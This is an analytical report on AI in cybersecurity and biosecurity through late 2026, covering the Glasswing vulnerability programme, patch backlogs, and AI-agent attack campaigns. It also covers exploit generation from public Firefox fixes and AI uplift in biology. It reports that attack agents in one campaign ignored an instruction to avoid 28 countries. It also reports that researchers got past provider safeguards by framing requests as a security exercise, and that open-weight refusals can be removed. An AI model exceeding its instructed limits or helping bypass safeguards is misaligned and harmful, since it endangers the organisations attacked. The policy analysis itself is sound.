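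The omitted repairs could be the larger part of the programme. Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reported in October that Glasswing had helped uncover more than 100,000 vulnerabilities. If that total includes Anthropic's own open-source findings, members found over 60,000 others. Some evidence suggests that members have been repairing them. Anthropic reported in May that one release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained more than five times the usual number of patches, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. But nobody outside these companies can count the repairs, so although the reply shows that VulnCheck's figures are incomplete, it doesn't show that Glasswing succeeded.

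VulnCheck's low count of exploited flaws is weak evidence against the programme, because a programme that got flaws patched before attackers used them would also have a low count. The duplicates suggest that Anthropic's queue was so slow that others often dealt with the flaws first, though a flaw that someone else has found and fixed no longer threatens anyone.

VulnCheck made a stronger case about the burden on maintainers. Anthropic reports that 94.2% of reviewed findings were real, but only about a sixth of all candidates were reviewed, and the rate counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix. Maintainers who receive unreviewed reports can have a much worse experience. One example is curl, a program for transferring data that a huge amount of other software uses. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), its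 lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor ones.

Experts have audited curl unusually thoroughly, so fewer real flaws are left to find and a larger share of reports will be false alarms. Most projects should see a smaller share. But the models also overstate how severe flaws are. Cornelißen repeated an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. A maintainer who wants to start with the worst flaws therefore can't rely on the model's ranking and has to read most of the reports.

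### Why repair is the slow step

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single release, Firefox 150, while testing Mythos Preview. That is nearly three times as many as the maintainers of 281 open-source projects had patched by 22 May. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found 22 Firefox vulnerabilities in two weeks.

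Firefox is open source too, so the difference lies in the organisation behind it. Mozilla pays engineers who know the code, decides when to publish a new version, and can send it automatically to most users. Other companies that fix their own code have also been quick. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's scanning product used the weaker Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic said they were quick largely because they did not have to wait for volunteers.

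A serious flaw that Mythos Preview finds in open-source software takes two weeks to patch on average. A volunteer patching ten such flaws one at a time would need 20 weeks, as long as the whole public window. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they had no spare capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. In October curl stopped accepting private reports of low- and medium-severity flaws because it was receiving so many.

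Maintainers can handle more flaws if someone else does part of the work. OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits run a project called Patch the Planet, in which experts check the model's findings and test a patch before the maintainers see it. OpenAI's *Daybreak* reports 1,885 findings across 65 projects, with 661 patches produced and 458 accepted, so maintainers had accepted patches for up to 24% of the findings. Fewer than 2% of Anthropic's candidates had a known patch in November. The comparison is rough, since OpenAI may have picked easier projects or counted fewer doubtful findings. Still, a maintainer can plausibly approve a tested patch faster than write one. According to its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, Anthropic also sends draft patches when it has them and offers to help maintainers finish them.

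AI can write many patches, but a bad patch can cause as much trouble as an attack. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world and disrupted many airports. Developers therefore test a patch for conflicts with other software before releasing it, and the organisations that use it often test it again. Anthropic's count of 629 patches includes only those that maintainers have released, and the company does not know how many users have installed them.

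Hospitals and utilities have less control over repairs than Mozilla. They bought most of their software, so they must wait for the supplier to release a patch and then find a time to install it without interrupting treatment or the water supply. Ee and Kraprayoon described them as "trailing-edge" organisations, with old systems and too little money for security. They can't match the salaries that banks offer security specialists, and training new specialists could take years. They also need staff who understand an AI tool well enough to supervise it.

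Such organisations survived partly because skilled attackers were scarce and had more attractive targets. Cheap hacking models weaken that protection. Security vendors have little incentive to build products for these organisations, since the market is small and every customer's systems are different.

### Whether Mythos Preview was distinctive

Some experts doubted that the model justified special treatment. The security specialist Bruce Schneier called Glasswing a "fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he also found it suspicious that maintainers had patched so few flaws and that Anthropic would not release the details.

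Anthropic has good reason to keep the details of unpatched flaws secret, since attackers could use them. But for each entry in the ledger, it publishes a *hash*, a short code computed from the full description of the flaw. When Anthropic later releases the description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text has not changed. This proves that Anthropic had the finding when it published the hash, but not that the finding is important.

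Epoch AI's review partly supports Schneier. It found clear evidence of a large advance in exploiting flaws, but not in discovering them. Serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. A much better model may not explain the whole rise, because Glasswing also paid for a great deal of searching. The organisations might have found many of the same flaws by spending as much on older models.

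There is some direct evidence that older models could have done so. The startup AISLE reported that even some small open-weight models recognised several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw in code that someone has already picked out is easier than finding it among millions of lines, so this result is only suggestive. In curl, where maintainers had already used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Stenberg saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools.

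Epoch AI thought that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better. A model that can write an exploit can use it to test whether a suspected flaw is real. The later figures on exaggerated severity are evidence against the claim about severity, though they may include findings from weaker Claude models.

If the review is right, Anthropic was justified in restricting Mythos Preview, because exploitation is the skill that attackers lacked. But most defenders did not need it to begin, because they could have found many flaws with models already on sale, as Anthropic advised them to do.

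### The cost to those left out

Saxe, who had argued against restricting closed models, made a fuller case in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* when the American government acted in June. He wrote that attackers could already break into most networks when they chose to. If a shortage of unknown flaws had been holding them back, breaches should have surged once AI tools arrived, and he saw no surge. He thought defenders had far more to gain, because each human engineer might eventually direct a hundred agents that find and fix problems.

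Saxe also argued that nobody knows in advance who will build the best defensive tools. Someone has to build a reliable system around a model before it can secure a company, and he expected the ideas to come from a wide range of people, including junior engineers, hobbyists and graduate students. Academics, for example, did much of the early work on fuzzing. Project Glasswing had no obvious place for such people, though individuals could apply to OpenAI's programme.

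Attacks involving AI rose sharply in the autumn, which weakened the argument that there had been no surge. Saxe's point about innovation still stands, but the backlog of repairs limits how much wider access can achieve. A company can fix the flaws it finds in its own code, but someone who searches other people's code adds to a queue that is already too long. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, another essay against the June order, identified the capacity to sort and patch flaws as the scarce resource. So wide access probably does most good among organisations that can make their own repairs, and much less among independent searchers unless they also write the patches.

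The early programmes left out most countries and small organisations. The first Glasswing members were mainly large American firms. The June expansion reached more than 15 countries, but Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools. OpenAI started its $1 billion programme in the United States and planned to extend it to partner countries later.

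The people left out still benefit from some of the work. When Microsoft or the maintainers of Linux repair a flaw, users in every country can install the patch, which is a good reason to start with the most widely used software. But those patches don't fix flaws in programs that a local supplier wrote for one country's tax office, or in a water company's unusual control system. The first group of members was unlikely to examine that code, but an attacker with an open-weight model can.

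### Triage, translation and distribution

Ee and Kraprayoon feared that developers would treat access as sufficient. They compared managed access to Covid-19 lockdowns, which gave governments time to produce vaccines. China's restrictions kept the virus out for about two years, but too few elderly people had received effective vaccines when the restrictions ended, and many died. To avoid a similar failure in computer security, Ee and Kraprayoon proposed a government-backed programme modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to develop and deliver Covid-19 vaccines.

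*Triage* means deciding whom to help first. A government can start with companies that protect many customers, such as cloud providers, or with services whose failure would do the most harm. Ee and Kraprayoon put energy, water, transport and communications ahead of other industries that American law treats as critical, such as shopping malls. They also wanted officials to consider how long each service would take to recover. A well-protected power grid might be back in hours, while a damaged water plant could take days. Software that many sectors share and devices that connect private networks to the internet also deserve early attention. The four vulnerabilities that attackers exploited most in 2024 were all in such devices.

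*Translation* means turning a general model into a tool that a particular organisation can use. A water utility can't let an untested AI agent change the settings on its pumps. American national laboratories could build detailed simulations of control systems, where developers could test such tools safely and operators could point out what would fail in practice. An American health research agency already spends over $40 million on a project of this kind for hospitals. Vendors currently have little reason to build these tools, so governments could also create a market by promising to buy those that meet a set standard.

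*Distribution* means getting the tools installed. Ee and Kraprayoon suggested temporarily placing engineers in hospitals and utilities, perhaps through a national service programme, and doing the same in allied countries. They thought banks and pension funds might help pay, because a failure of shared software would cost them a great deal.

Companies have since started parts of this. In September OpenAI announced a pilot that trains staff at public bodies and water systems, and its partners have built its models into more than 35 products and services. In October Anthropic began a programme that sends engineers to the operators of power grids, water systems and transport networks. At the launch, Anthropic (2026) admitted that Glasswing had not yet reduced the risk enough.

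These efforts help a small utility more than access to a powerful model does, but companies run them, and Ee and Kraprayoon doubted that companies alone would do enough. The work is also harder than delivering a vaccine, which suits almost everyone, because each utility has its own mix of old equipment. A programme on this scale would probably take years. Ee and Kraprayoon assumed that open-weight models trailed the frontier by about eight months, but the gap proved shorter for exploit writing.

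Most of the money so far pays for the use of AI models, but the shortage is of people. Of Anthropic's April pledge, only the $4 million in donations was cash that open-source organisations could spend on staff, and the rest was credits for using models. The $35 million fund for open-source security that it added in August also consists of credits. Credits can pay for a model to draft and test patches, but maintainers still have to review them, and a hospital needs someone to install them.

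## Cyberattacks after comparable models became widely available

When Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August 2026, defenders lost most of their head start in writing exploits. The months since are the first test of whether that head start helped.

If the early work helped, attacks should still rise, but mainly against organisations that had not repaired their systems. Attackers should have little success with new flaws in the widely used software that defenders had already searched. If the work came too late or reached too few people, attackers should find new flaws in that software and exploit them on a large scale before anyone can install a patch. If the danger was exaggerated, GLM-5.3 should have made little difference, and break-ins should have stayed close to their earlier trend.

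If the autumn passes without a disaster, that could mean the early work succeeded or that the danger was exaggerated. The total number of attacks could help distinguish these explanations, but public records of attacks are poor.

### Attacks during the summer

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an early sign of what attackers might soon do. Brockman said the agents combined previously unknown flaws with login details that had leaked online. He expected typical attackers to gain comparable abilities within months, and thought an open-weight model due at the end of August, evidently GLM-5.3, would probably make the threat grow much faster.

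Brockman advised companies to give their security staff AI agents, check systems exposed to the internet first, and let the agents draft repairs for people to review. When he tried this on his own simple website, ChatGPT found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them within the next hour.

The same job is much harder in a large company. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes an emergency repair effort by more than 250 people. They closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day, but 37% of the findings were duplicates. Later checks showed that some approved patches had not yet reached all the affected systems. Few of the organisations Brockman was addressing could assign 250 people to such an effort.

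Attackers were also getting better tools. In July a developer released ARTEX, a free program for testing a network's defences by attacking it. A person gives it a goal, and an AI model plans the steps, runs the tools and decides what to try next. It can attack many targets at once. Criminals and state-backed groups adopted it within weeks, according to *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (The Hacker News, 2026).

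The developer removed ARTEX from its main download site on 8 October, but copies were already circulating. A survey of internet data from June to late November found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed online, of which 7,596 first appeared after the removal. Some of the panels belong to researchers and legitimate testers. Removing the program did little to stop its spread, much as withdrawing a model's weights after publication would do little to stop theirs.

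*The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) draws on an investigation by the security company GreyNoise to describe a campaign that began on 31 August. One operator used a few hundred AI agents to attack print-management software through two flaws that had become public four days earlier. The agents broke into their first victim in under four hours. The next morning they broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds, and they eventually broke into 395 organisations, half of them schools, in 48 countries. The agents ran on a cheap open-weight model and did not follow an instruction to avoid 28 countries.

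Ezra and Zhang published their article with a16z, a venture capital firm, and GreyNoise sells security data, so both sources have reasons to stress the danger. But the number of victims is specific and consistent with what governments later reported.

### What governments reported in the autumn

On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It blamed attack programs like ARTEX, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. It added that attackers were using no new weaknesses, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

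Three weeks earlier, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, had warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. He pointed to the surge in software fixes, with more than a thousand flaws patched in the core of the Linux operating system in one month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. The two statements are compatible if attackers were mostly using AI to exploit old weaknesses rather than newly discovered ones.

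One of the few hard counts comes from Japan, where the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). That is about eight times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 reports a month, and AI is a suspected factor in many of the cases. But a single break-in at a shared supplier could lead many of its customers to file reports.

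The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX on 13 November and a broader warning about such programs on 5 December. The December warning described campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement. The FBI named no victims and gave no count. The American cybersecurity agency, CISA, wrote that it had responded to "numerous" incidents but did not distinguish failed attempts from break-ins.

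Better figures are available for some individual campaigns. The Korean and ConnectWise cases come from the FBI's November alert, which Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reproduced, and the Vapor Panda case comes from the security company CrowdStrike.

| Campaign | Scale | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Print-management software, from 31 August | Organisations in 48 countries | 395 break-ins |
| South Korean financial institutions | Several institutions | Personal data of about 67,000 people stolen |
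| Customers of ConnectWise, a supplier of IT software | Attempted sign-ins to more than 2,250 customers' cloud accounts | High-level access in under three hours in several cases |
| Vapor Panda, a China-based group, October | More than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries | Malicious software planted at nine |

AI helped attackers reach many targets quickly, but they did not always make much progress against them. Vapor Panda planted malicious software at fewer than 5% of its targets. In the campaigns investigators have documented, people still chose the targets and supervised the attacks.

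AI can be blamed for disruptions it didn't cause. In November, outages disrupted Microsoft's services and several American agencies. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, noted that officials attributed most of them to technical faults, although the Department of Agriculture reported a security incident.

This record suggests that cheap, capable models make some difference to attackers. But it doesn't show attackers exploiting new flaws on a mass scale, which one would expect if the early work had failed completely. Most of the documented damage came from weaknesses that organisations could already have fixed.

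That last point is awkward for the early-access programmes, which concentrated on finding unknown flaws. The programmes may have led to enough of these being fixed that attackers had to rely on known ones. Or attackers may never have needed new flaws, as the security specialist Adrian Sanabria suggested in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (Sanabria, 2026). He wrote that years-old flaws were still earning criminals enough money, and that he had seen no increase in the use of unknown ones. If he is right, many victims needed help with ordinary maintenance more than a frontier model.

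### The PHP flaws

The closest thing to a widespread emergency came in October. Security researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. PHP's maintainers released emergency fixes on 21 October, The Next Web reported that month. But word of the flaws had leaked, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026).

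Ezra and Zhang reported that attempts to exploit the flaws reached Amazon's decoy servers 12 hours before the fix was available. Working attacks followed within three days. By 26 October attackers had also broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

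The episode is modest evidence that defenders benefit from searching early. They found two dangerous flaws in some of the world's most widely used software, and a patch was ready before attackers could do widespread damage. If a criminal group had found the flaws first, website owners might have had no warning. But defenders nearly lost this advantage because of the leak. Finding a flaw first helps only if they can keep it secret until the patch is ready, and a small hint may now be enough to reveal it.

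Open-source projects usually share news of a serious flaw with a limited group while they prepare the fix. That practice assumes that a vague rumour is of little use to an outsider. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an open-source developer who tested this assumption. He told his AI agents only roughly what a flaw was about, and they found it before a public patch existed.

### The order of publishing and delivering fixes

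Even when nothing leaks, many projects publish their fixes before users receive them. Mozilla puts security fixes for Firefox into its public source code, describes them as ordinary improvements, and delivers them to users in a later release. The period between publication and delivery is called the *patch gap*. An attacker who recognises that a change is a security fix can learn about the flaw while ordinary users are still vulnerable.

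Turning a security fix into an exploit used to take an expert a lot of time. Ament and colleagues had GLM-5.3 do this for Firefox, and every exploit it produced started from a fix that was public but not yet in the released version. The model worked alone, used only information that was public on the day of each release, and succeeded against every version that was current between 17 September and 26 October. Each attempt had up to 48 hours, and the fastest success took 12 hours.

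The $1,000 cost per version excludes preparation. The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, including early tests and a realistic practice environment. A criminal group would have to pay for some of that too, but could reuse the setup for later releases. No provider's safeguards, including those of Z.ai's own service, stopped the work. The researchers had described the task as a security exercise, but their requests otherwise looked like an attacker's.

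The same approach failed against Google's Chrome browser after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues did not take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since a better model or better instructions might succeed. The attacks on the newest Firefox versions also depended on a separate, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October. The fix should make similar attacks harder.

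In November, Laurente-Ticong (2026) reported in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* that Google had discovered a program real attackers had built to do this.

The obvious remedy is for a project to deliver a fix before publishing it. Ament and colleagues recommended keeping fixes private until a project is ready to deliver them, and moving them from test versions to the main release faster. They also advised against publishing several fixes together if an attacker could combine the flaws.

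Firefox and Chrome now send out updates every week, but attackers may still have time to exploit a flaw between the publication of its fix and the next update. Suppose a project publishes fixes at random times and delivers each one in the next weekly update. If an attacker needs between half a day and two days to write an exploit, users are exposed for about two to three days on average, and for up to six and a half days. The exposure is longer if a fix misses the next update or if users are slow to install it.

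Open-source projects rely on outsiders to examine changes, so a fix made privately has fewer reviewers and a greater chance of shipping with errors. The secrecy also ends once the patch is released, because an attacker can compare the old program with the new one to find what was fixed. Anthropic has shown that Mythos can do this with Windows, whose source code is not public. Ament and colleagues had not tested open-weight models on this task, but they expected the threat to grow.

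Changing the order therefore helps most with products that update themselves quickly, like browsers. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) notes that the researchers were most worried about routers and phones, whose updates often take weeks or months to arrive. For those devices, the manufacturers would have to deliver updates faster.

### Why attacks rose

GLM-5.3 may have added to the rise by giving attackers a powerful new tool, but it did not start it. The FBI traced criminal use of ARTEX to at least August, and GLM-5.3's weights came out only at the end of that month.

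Cheaper and slightly older models are a better explanation for how the attacks began. In August the security company XBOW reported that models in the class of GLM-5.2 could now complete moderately complex attacks, which such models had struggled with six months earlier. Its head of AI, Albert Ziegler, said in *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) that an open model given a long task would previously just "get lost". Because these models are cheap, attackers can also run them for longer, and the models sometimes outperform a frontier model that way. For this kind of attack, a model only has to be good enough to be useful, and that is hard to judge from the 4-to-7-month lag behind the frontier.

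ARTEX and similar programs probably mattered as much as the models, because they let people with few technical skills use the models. Martin reported the NCSC's view that the tools these programs run offer only what a typical attacker could already get. The programs' advantage was their speed, persistence and low cost.

Resold access to closed models is harder to assess because the NCSC mentioned it alongside open models but did not estimate how many attacks used each. The split matters for policy because developers can reduce attacks that use resold access by checking their customers more carefully, but those checks do nothing to stop attackers who run open models on their own machines. An open model was sufficient for at least one large attack, the print-management campaign.

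Defenders' repairs may also have contributed to the rise in attacks. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security flaws in Firefox a month through 2025 and 423 in April 2026, according to figures that Willison quoted. Each published fix protects people who install it but can also show attackers how to reach people who don't, so a large number of fixes can make slow updaters less safe for a time. The print-management attack followed this pattern, starting four days after the flaws became public. But Firefox's surge in fixes came in April and the NCSC dates the rise in attacks to September, so disclosure alone doesn't explain the timing. Attackers also needed cheap models that could exploit the disclosed flaws.

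Finally, investigators may be recognising AI's role in more attacks. The NCSC reported that AI attack programs are noisy and easy to detect, and agencies have published lists of signs to look for. Some attacks that now count as AI-assisted would have gone unclassified a year ago. This could inflate the British and American accounts, but it can't explain much of the Japanese increase, because that count includes every reported breach by unauthorised access, whether or not AI was used.

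Cheap models and ready-made attack programs together are the most likely main cause of the rise in cyberattacks. There is too little evidence to estimate with any confidence how much each cause contributed.

### Lambert's reconsideration

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, changed his emphasis during the autumn. Before the October disclosures, he argued that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected more security incidents, but thought they would reflect existing trends speeding up. His main evidence was GLM-5.3, a comparable model that had been public for more than a month without much visible change.

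GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had been preparing for almost five months, which weakens this argument. If their work helped, the calm in September is weak evidence of what would have happened if a comparable model had been widely available in April, before they had prepared. A month may also be too short for criminals to build a new model into their operations. However, the 629 known open-source patches are probably too few to account for the calm. Private repairs by large companies might have prevented more attacks.

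At the end of October, after the PHP flaws and others, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it. He admitted he should have defined "fine", and he gave more credit to people who had predicted a period of instability. He now expected the industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it handles software. He still thought some early warnings had been exaggerated, such as podcaster Rob Wiblin's prediction of "an actual disaster" if criminals obtained Mythos.

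Lambert pointed to the Firefox experiment as a reason for calm. Finding a flaw is only one step towards doing harm, and an attacker with a working exploit must still get people to visit a malicious website. But attackers already know how to do that, so this step probably slows them less than lacking an exploit did.

He distinguished between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure failing. The evidence up to early December mostly fits the first, milder outcome. The FBI and CISA have reported attacks on infrastructure organisations but have not named the victims or described the damage, so outsiders cannot tell how close any of them came to a serious failure.

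### The missing comparison

Researchers can't measure what effect the early work had that autumn, because they have no comparable case without it. Nobody released Mythos Preview's weights in April, and no similar country went without the patches, because software companies deliver them worldwide.

Comparing Glasswing members with other organisations would be misleading. Members run important systems, which makes them attractive targets, but many also have unusually good security teams. Their rate of break-ins could therefore differ from that of other organisations even if membership had no effect.

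Comparing pieces of software is more promising. Researchers could match programs that defenders had searched before September with similar programs that nobody had searched, then count how often attackers later broke into each group through new flaws. The comparison would still be imperfect because defenders searched the most widely used programs first. It would also miss attacks that failed or that patches prevented.

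Governments could help by publishing more about confirmed break-ins, including whether a patch existed and how long it had been available. If most victims had left an available patch uninstalled for months, installing it sooner would have helped them more than finding the flaw earlier. The priority would instead be to deliver patches faster if most attackers were using flaws that had been public for only a few days, as in the print-management campaign.

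## Biological defences, which take longer to build

A software company can fix a serious flaw within weeks and send the patch to millions of users overnight, but vaccinating people against a new virus takes much longer. Researchers have to develop a vaccine and test it on volunteers, factories have to produce it, and health services have to persuade people to take it. The first Covid-19 vaccines reached the public a record eleven months or so after scientists published the virus's genome, and much of the world waited longer. A lag of 4 to 7 months is long enough for many software repairs but for very little of the work in biology, so people building biological defences have to start much earlier.

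### When the biological window opened

Two companies' decisions in 2025 give a rough starting date. On 22 May, Anthropic announced stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). The company's policy required them for any model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that it had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but could no longer rule it out. The main new safeguard was a set of *classifiers*, separate models that read requests and answers and block a narrow range of information, at first only about biological weapons.

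Part of the evidence came from planning trials described in Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefence experts gave the plans written with Claude 4 models much higher scores and found far fewer critical failures in them. Even with a good plan, a person would still have much to do to acquire a weapon. In a 2024 laboratory trial with eight people, Anthropic saw no benefit from Claude, although all eight did surprisingly well at the basic tasks.

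OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025, when it classed ChatGPT agent as "High" risk in biology, its first model to get that rating, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk*. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, according to its safety report, *ChatGPT agent*. But earlier models had come close to the threshold, and OpenAI worried that a series of small improvements would cross it unnoticed.

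The test results behind that decision were mixed. On questions about mistakes in laboratory procedures, every model scored below 42%, the median for 19 scientists with doctorates. On questions about unwritten know-how, every model scored above 63%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, but none scored above the 80% that experts achieved by consensus. Seven outside specialists thought that people with some laboratory experience would gain most. They also found errors that could waste months of a semi-experienced user's work.

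Because these were precautions, they are better evidence of when the warning came than of when the danger began. The warning matters more for preparation. Toner had already judged in April 2025 that the time to prepare had begun.

### What AI help does for novices

The largest laboratory trial so far took place that summer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models. Over eight weeks, they attempted five tasks that modelled the process of making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

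With so few successes, the trial could have missed a moderate effect. People with AI tended to get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the success rate, to 2.62. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

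AI helps novices much more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Those with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. The models often did better alone than with a novice's help, so people who learn to use them well may gain more than the participants did.

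*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviewed the wider literature and likewise concluded that AI helps mainly with digital tasks and that physical skill remains a substantial barrier. It also cited an analysis arguing that this barrier is overstated. No published study had shown AI designing a new human pathogen that then worked in a laboratory.

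In hindsight, the two companies probably acted before their models could help a novice very much. A useful warning should come that early, but the trial's result applies only to models from mid-2025. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold benefit. On that view, even a large gain in novices' laboratory skill would not make an attack likely, though doubling the chance of a possible pandemic is serious.

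### What open-weight models can do and refuse

Anyone can now download a model with more general ability than the ones that prompted the decisions of 2025. In July 2026, CAISI rated GLM-5.2 about equal overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released seven months after Claude Opus 4. If biological ability has kept pace with general ability, defenders had at most about 13 months to prepare, from May 2025 to June 2026, when Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights.

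That "if" matters because CAISI's biology test measured how readily and in how much detail a model answered sensitive questions, not whether the answers were correct. GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the American models, and in more detail, but it answered fewer than other Chinese models. Publicly known tricks for getting around its refusals often made its answers less detailed, but because its weights are open, users can remove the refusals instead.

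*DRYLAB-Bench* (2026) compares models more directly by scoring how risky the mutations they design on a computer would be. In one of its three conditions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.53 on the tasks it did not refuse, close to GLM-5.3's 0.49 and below Kimi K3's 0.63. When refusals counted as zero, GPT-5.6 Sol fell to 0.29, while the two open-weight models' scores hardly changed. On this test, refusals set the closed model apart. The test involves no laboratory work, so a high score does not mean that a user could make anything.

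Tests with people are rarer. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices had five hours to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, using either Kimi K3 or a new model, Beam. Beam's developer wanted to know whether releasing Beam would add to the risk by helping novices more than Kimi K3 did. The trial could not settle this because it was small, its results were not statistically significant, and it covered only one virus.

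Specialised biological AI tools add to the problem posed by general-purpose chatbots. Chan and colleagues cited a survey which found that 61.5% of the tools it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. They also described a case showing the limits of filtering training data. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, excluded viruses that infect humans from its training data, but other researchers partly restored the missing ability with further training.

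### Screening orders for DNA

Someone with good instructions from an AI model still needs biological material, and many laboratories get theirs by ordering synthetic DNA. A supplier can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. These checks work the same way whichever AI model the customer used, so they remain useful after models spread. IFP, an American think tank, considers DNA orders the most promising place to intervene, because an order shows both what someone wants and who wants it.

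More than 700 companies in 81 countries provide synthetic DNA or related material, according to figures from the biosecurity organisation IBBIS, reproduced by Longterm Wiki. But publishing a model's weights does not create more of these suppliers, and they are much easier to find than everyone who might download a model. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) puts the American share of the world market at 55%, so American rules alone can reach a large part of the trade.

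The United States has only recently put real force behind its rules. Its 2024 framework rested on an executive order that President Trump rescinded in January 2025, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *For Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers* explains. He ordered a replacement that May, and the White House issued it on 5 November 2026, 15 months after his deadline. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main provisions:

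- Anyone who receives federal money for life-sciences research must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers.
- Those suppliers must verify customers, report suspicious orders and use screening software that a government institute, NIST, has tested.
- New benchtop machines, which print DNA inside a laboratory, must refuse any job that approved software has not authorised.
- Violators can lose their funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years.

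The policy takes full effect in October 2027, about two and a half years after the order. It doesn't cover privately funded buyers, a later president could change it, and NIST's work depends on funding that Congress has not guaranteed. Bills in both chambers would cover more of the market. The open letter *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* shows that people who disagree about AI policy in general can agree on mandatory screening.

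Britain published voluntary guidance for suppliers in October 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding duties in December 2025 as part of a draft law on biotechnology. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules might spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to follow them.

Screening coverage is still incomplete. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* sets a goal for 2030 that more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers, and that 90% of suppliers recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If exactly 80% screened and nine in ten of those did it well, a dangerous order sent to a randomly chosen supplier would be screened effectively 72% of the time. That would deter many people, but a determined buyer could keep looking for a careless supplier. The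 strategy therefore also recommends keeping it hard for outsiders to tell which suppliers are careless.

AI may also weaken screening. Monrad and colleagues (2026) warned in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that many current screening methods may be inadequate without updates, and that screening could one day become less reliable than they had hoped. Updates are quick to distribute, since a supplier can install new screening software much as a company installs a patch. But there is again a shortage of people. IFP counted fewer than 50 people worldwide who work on DNA security full-time, and Monrad and colleagues knew of nobody who works full-time on securing benchtop machines.

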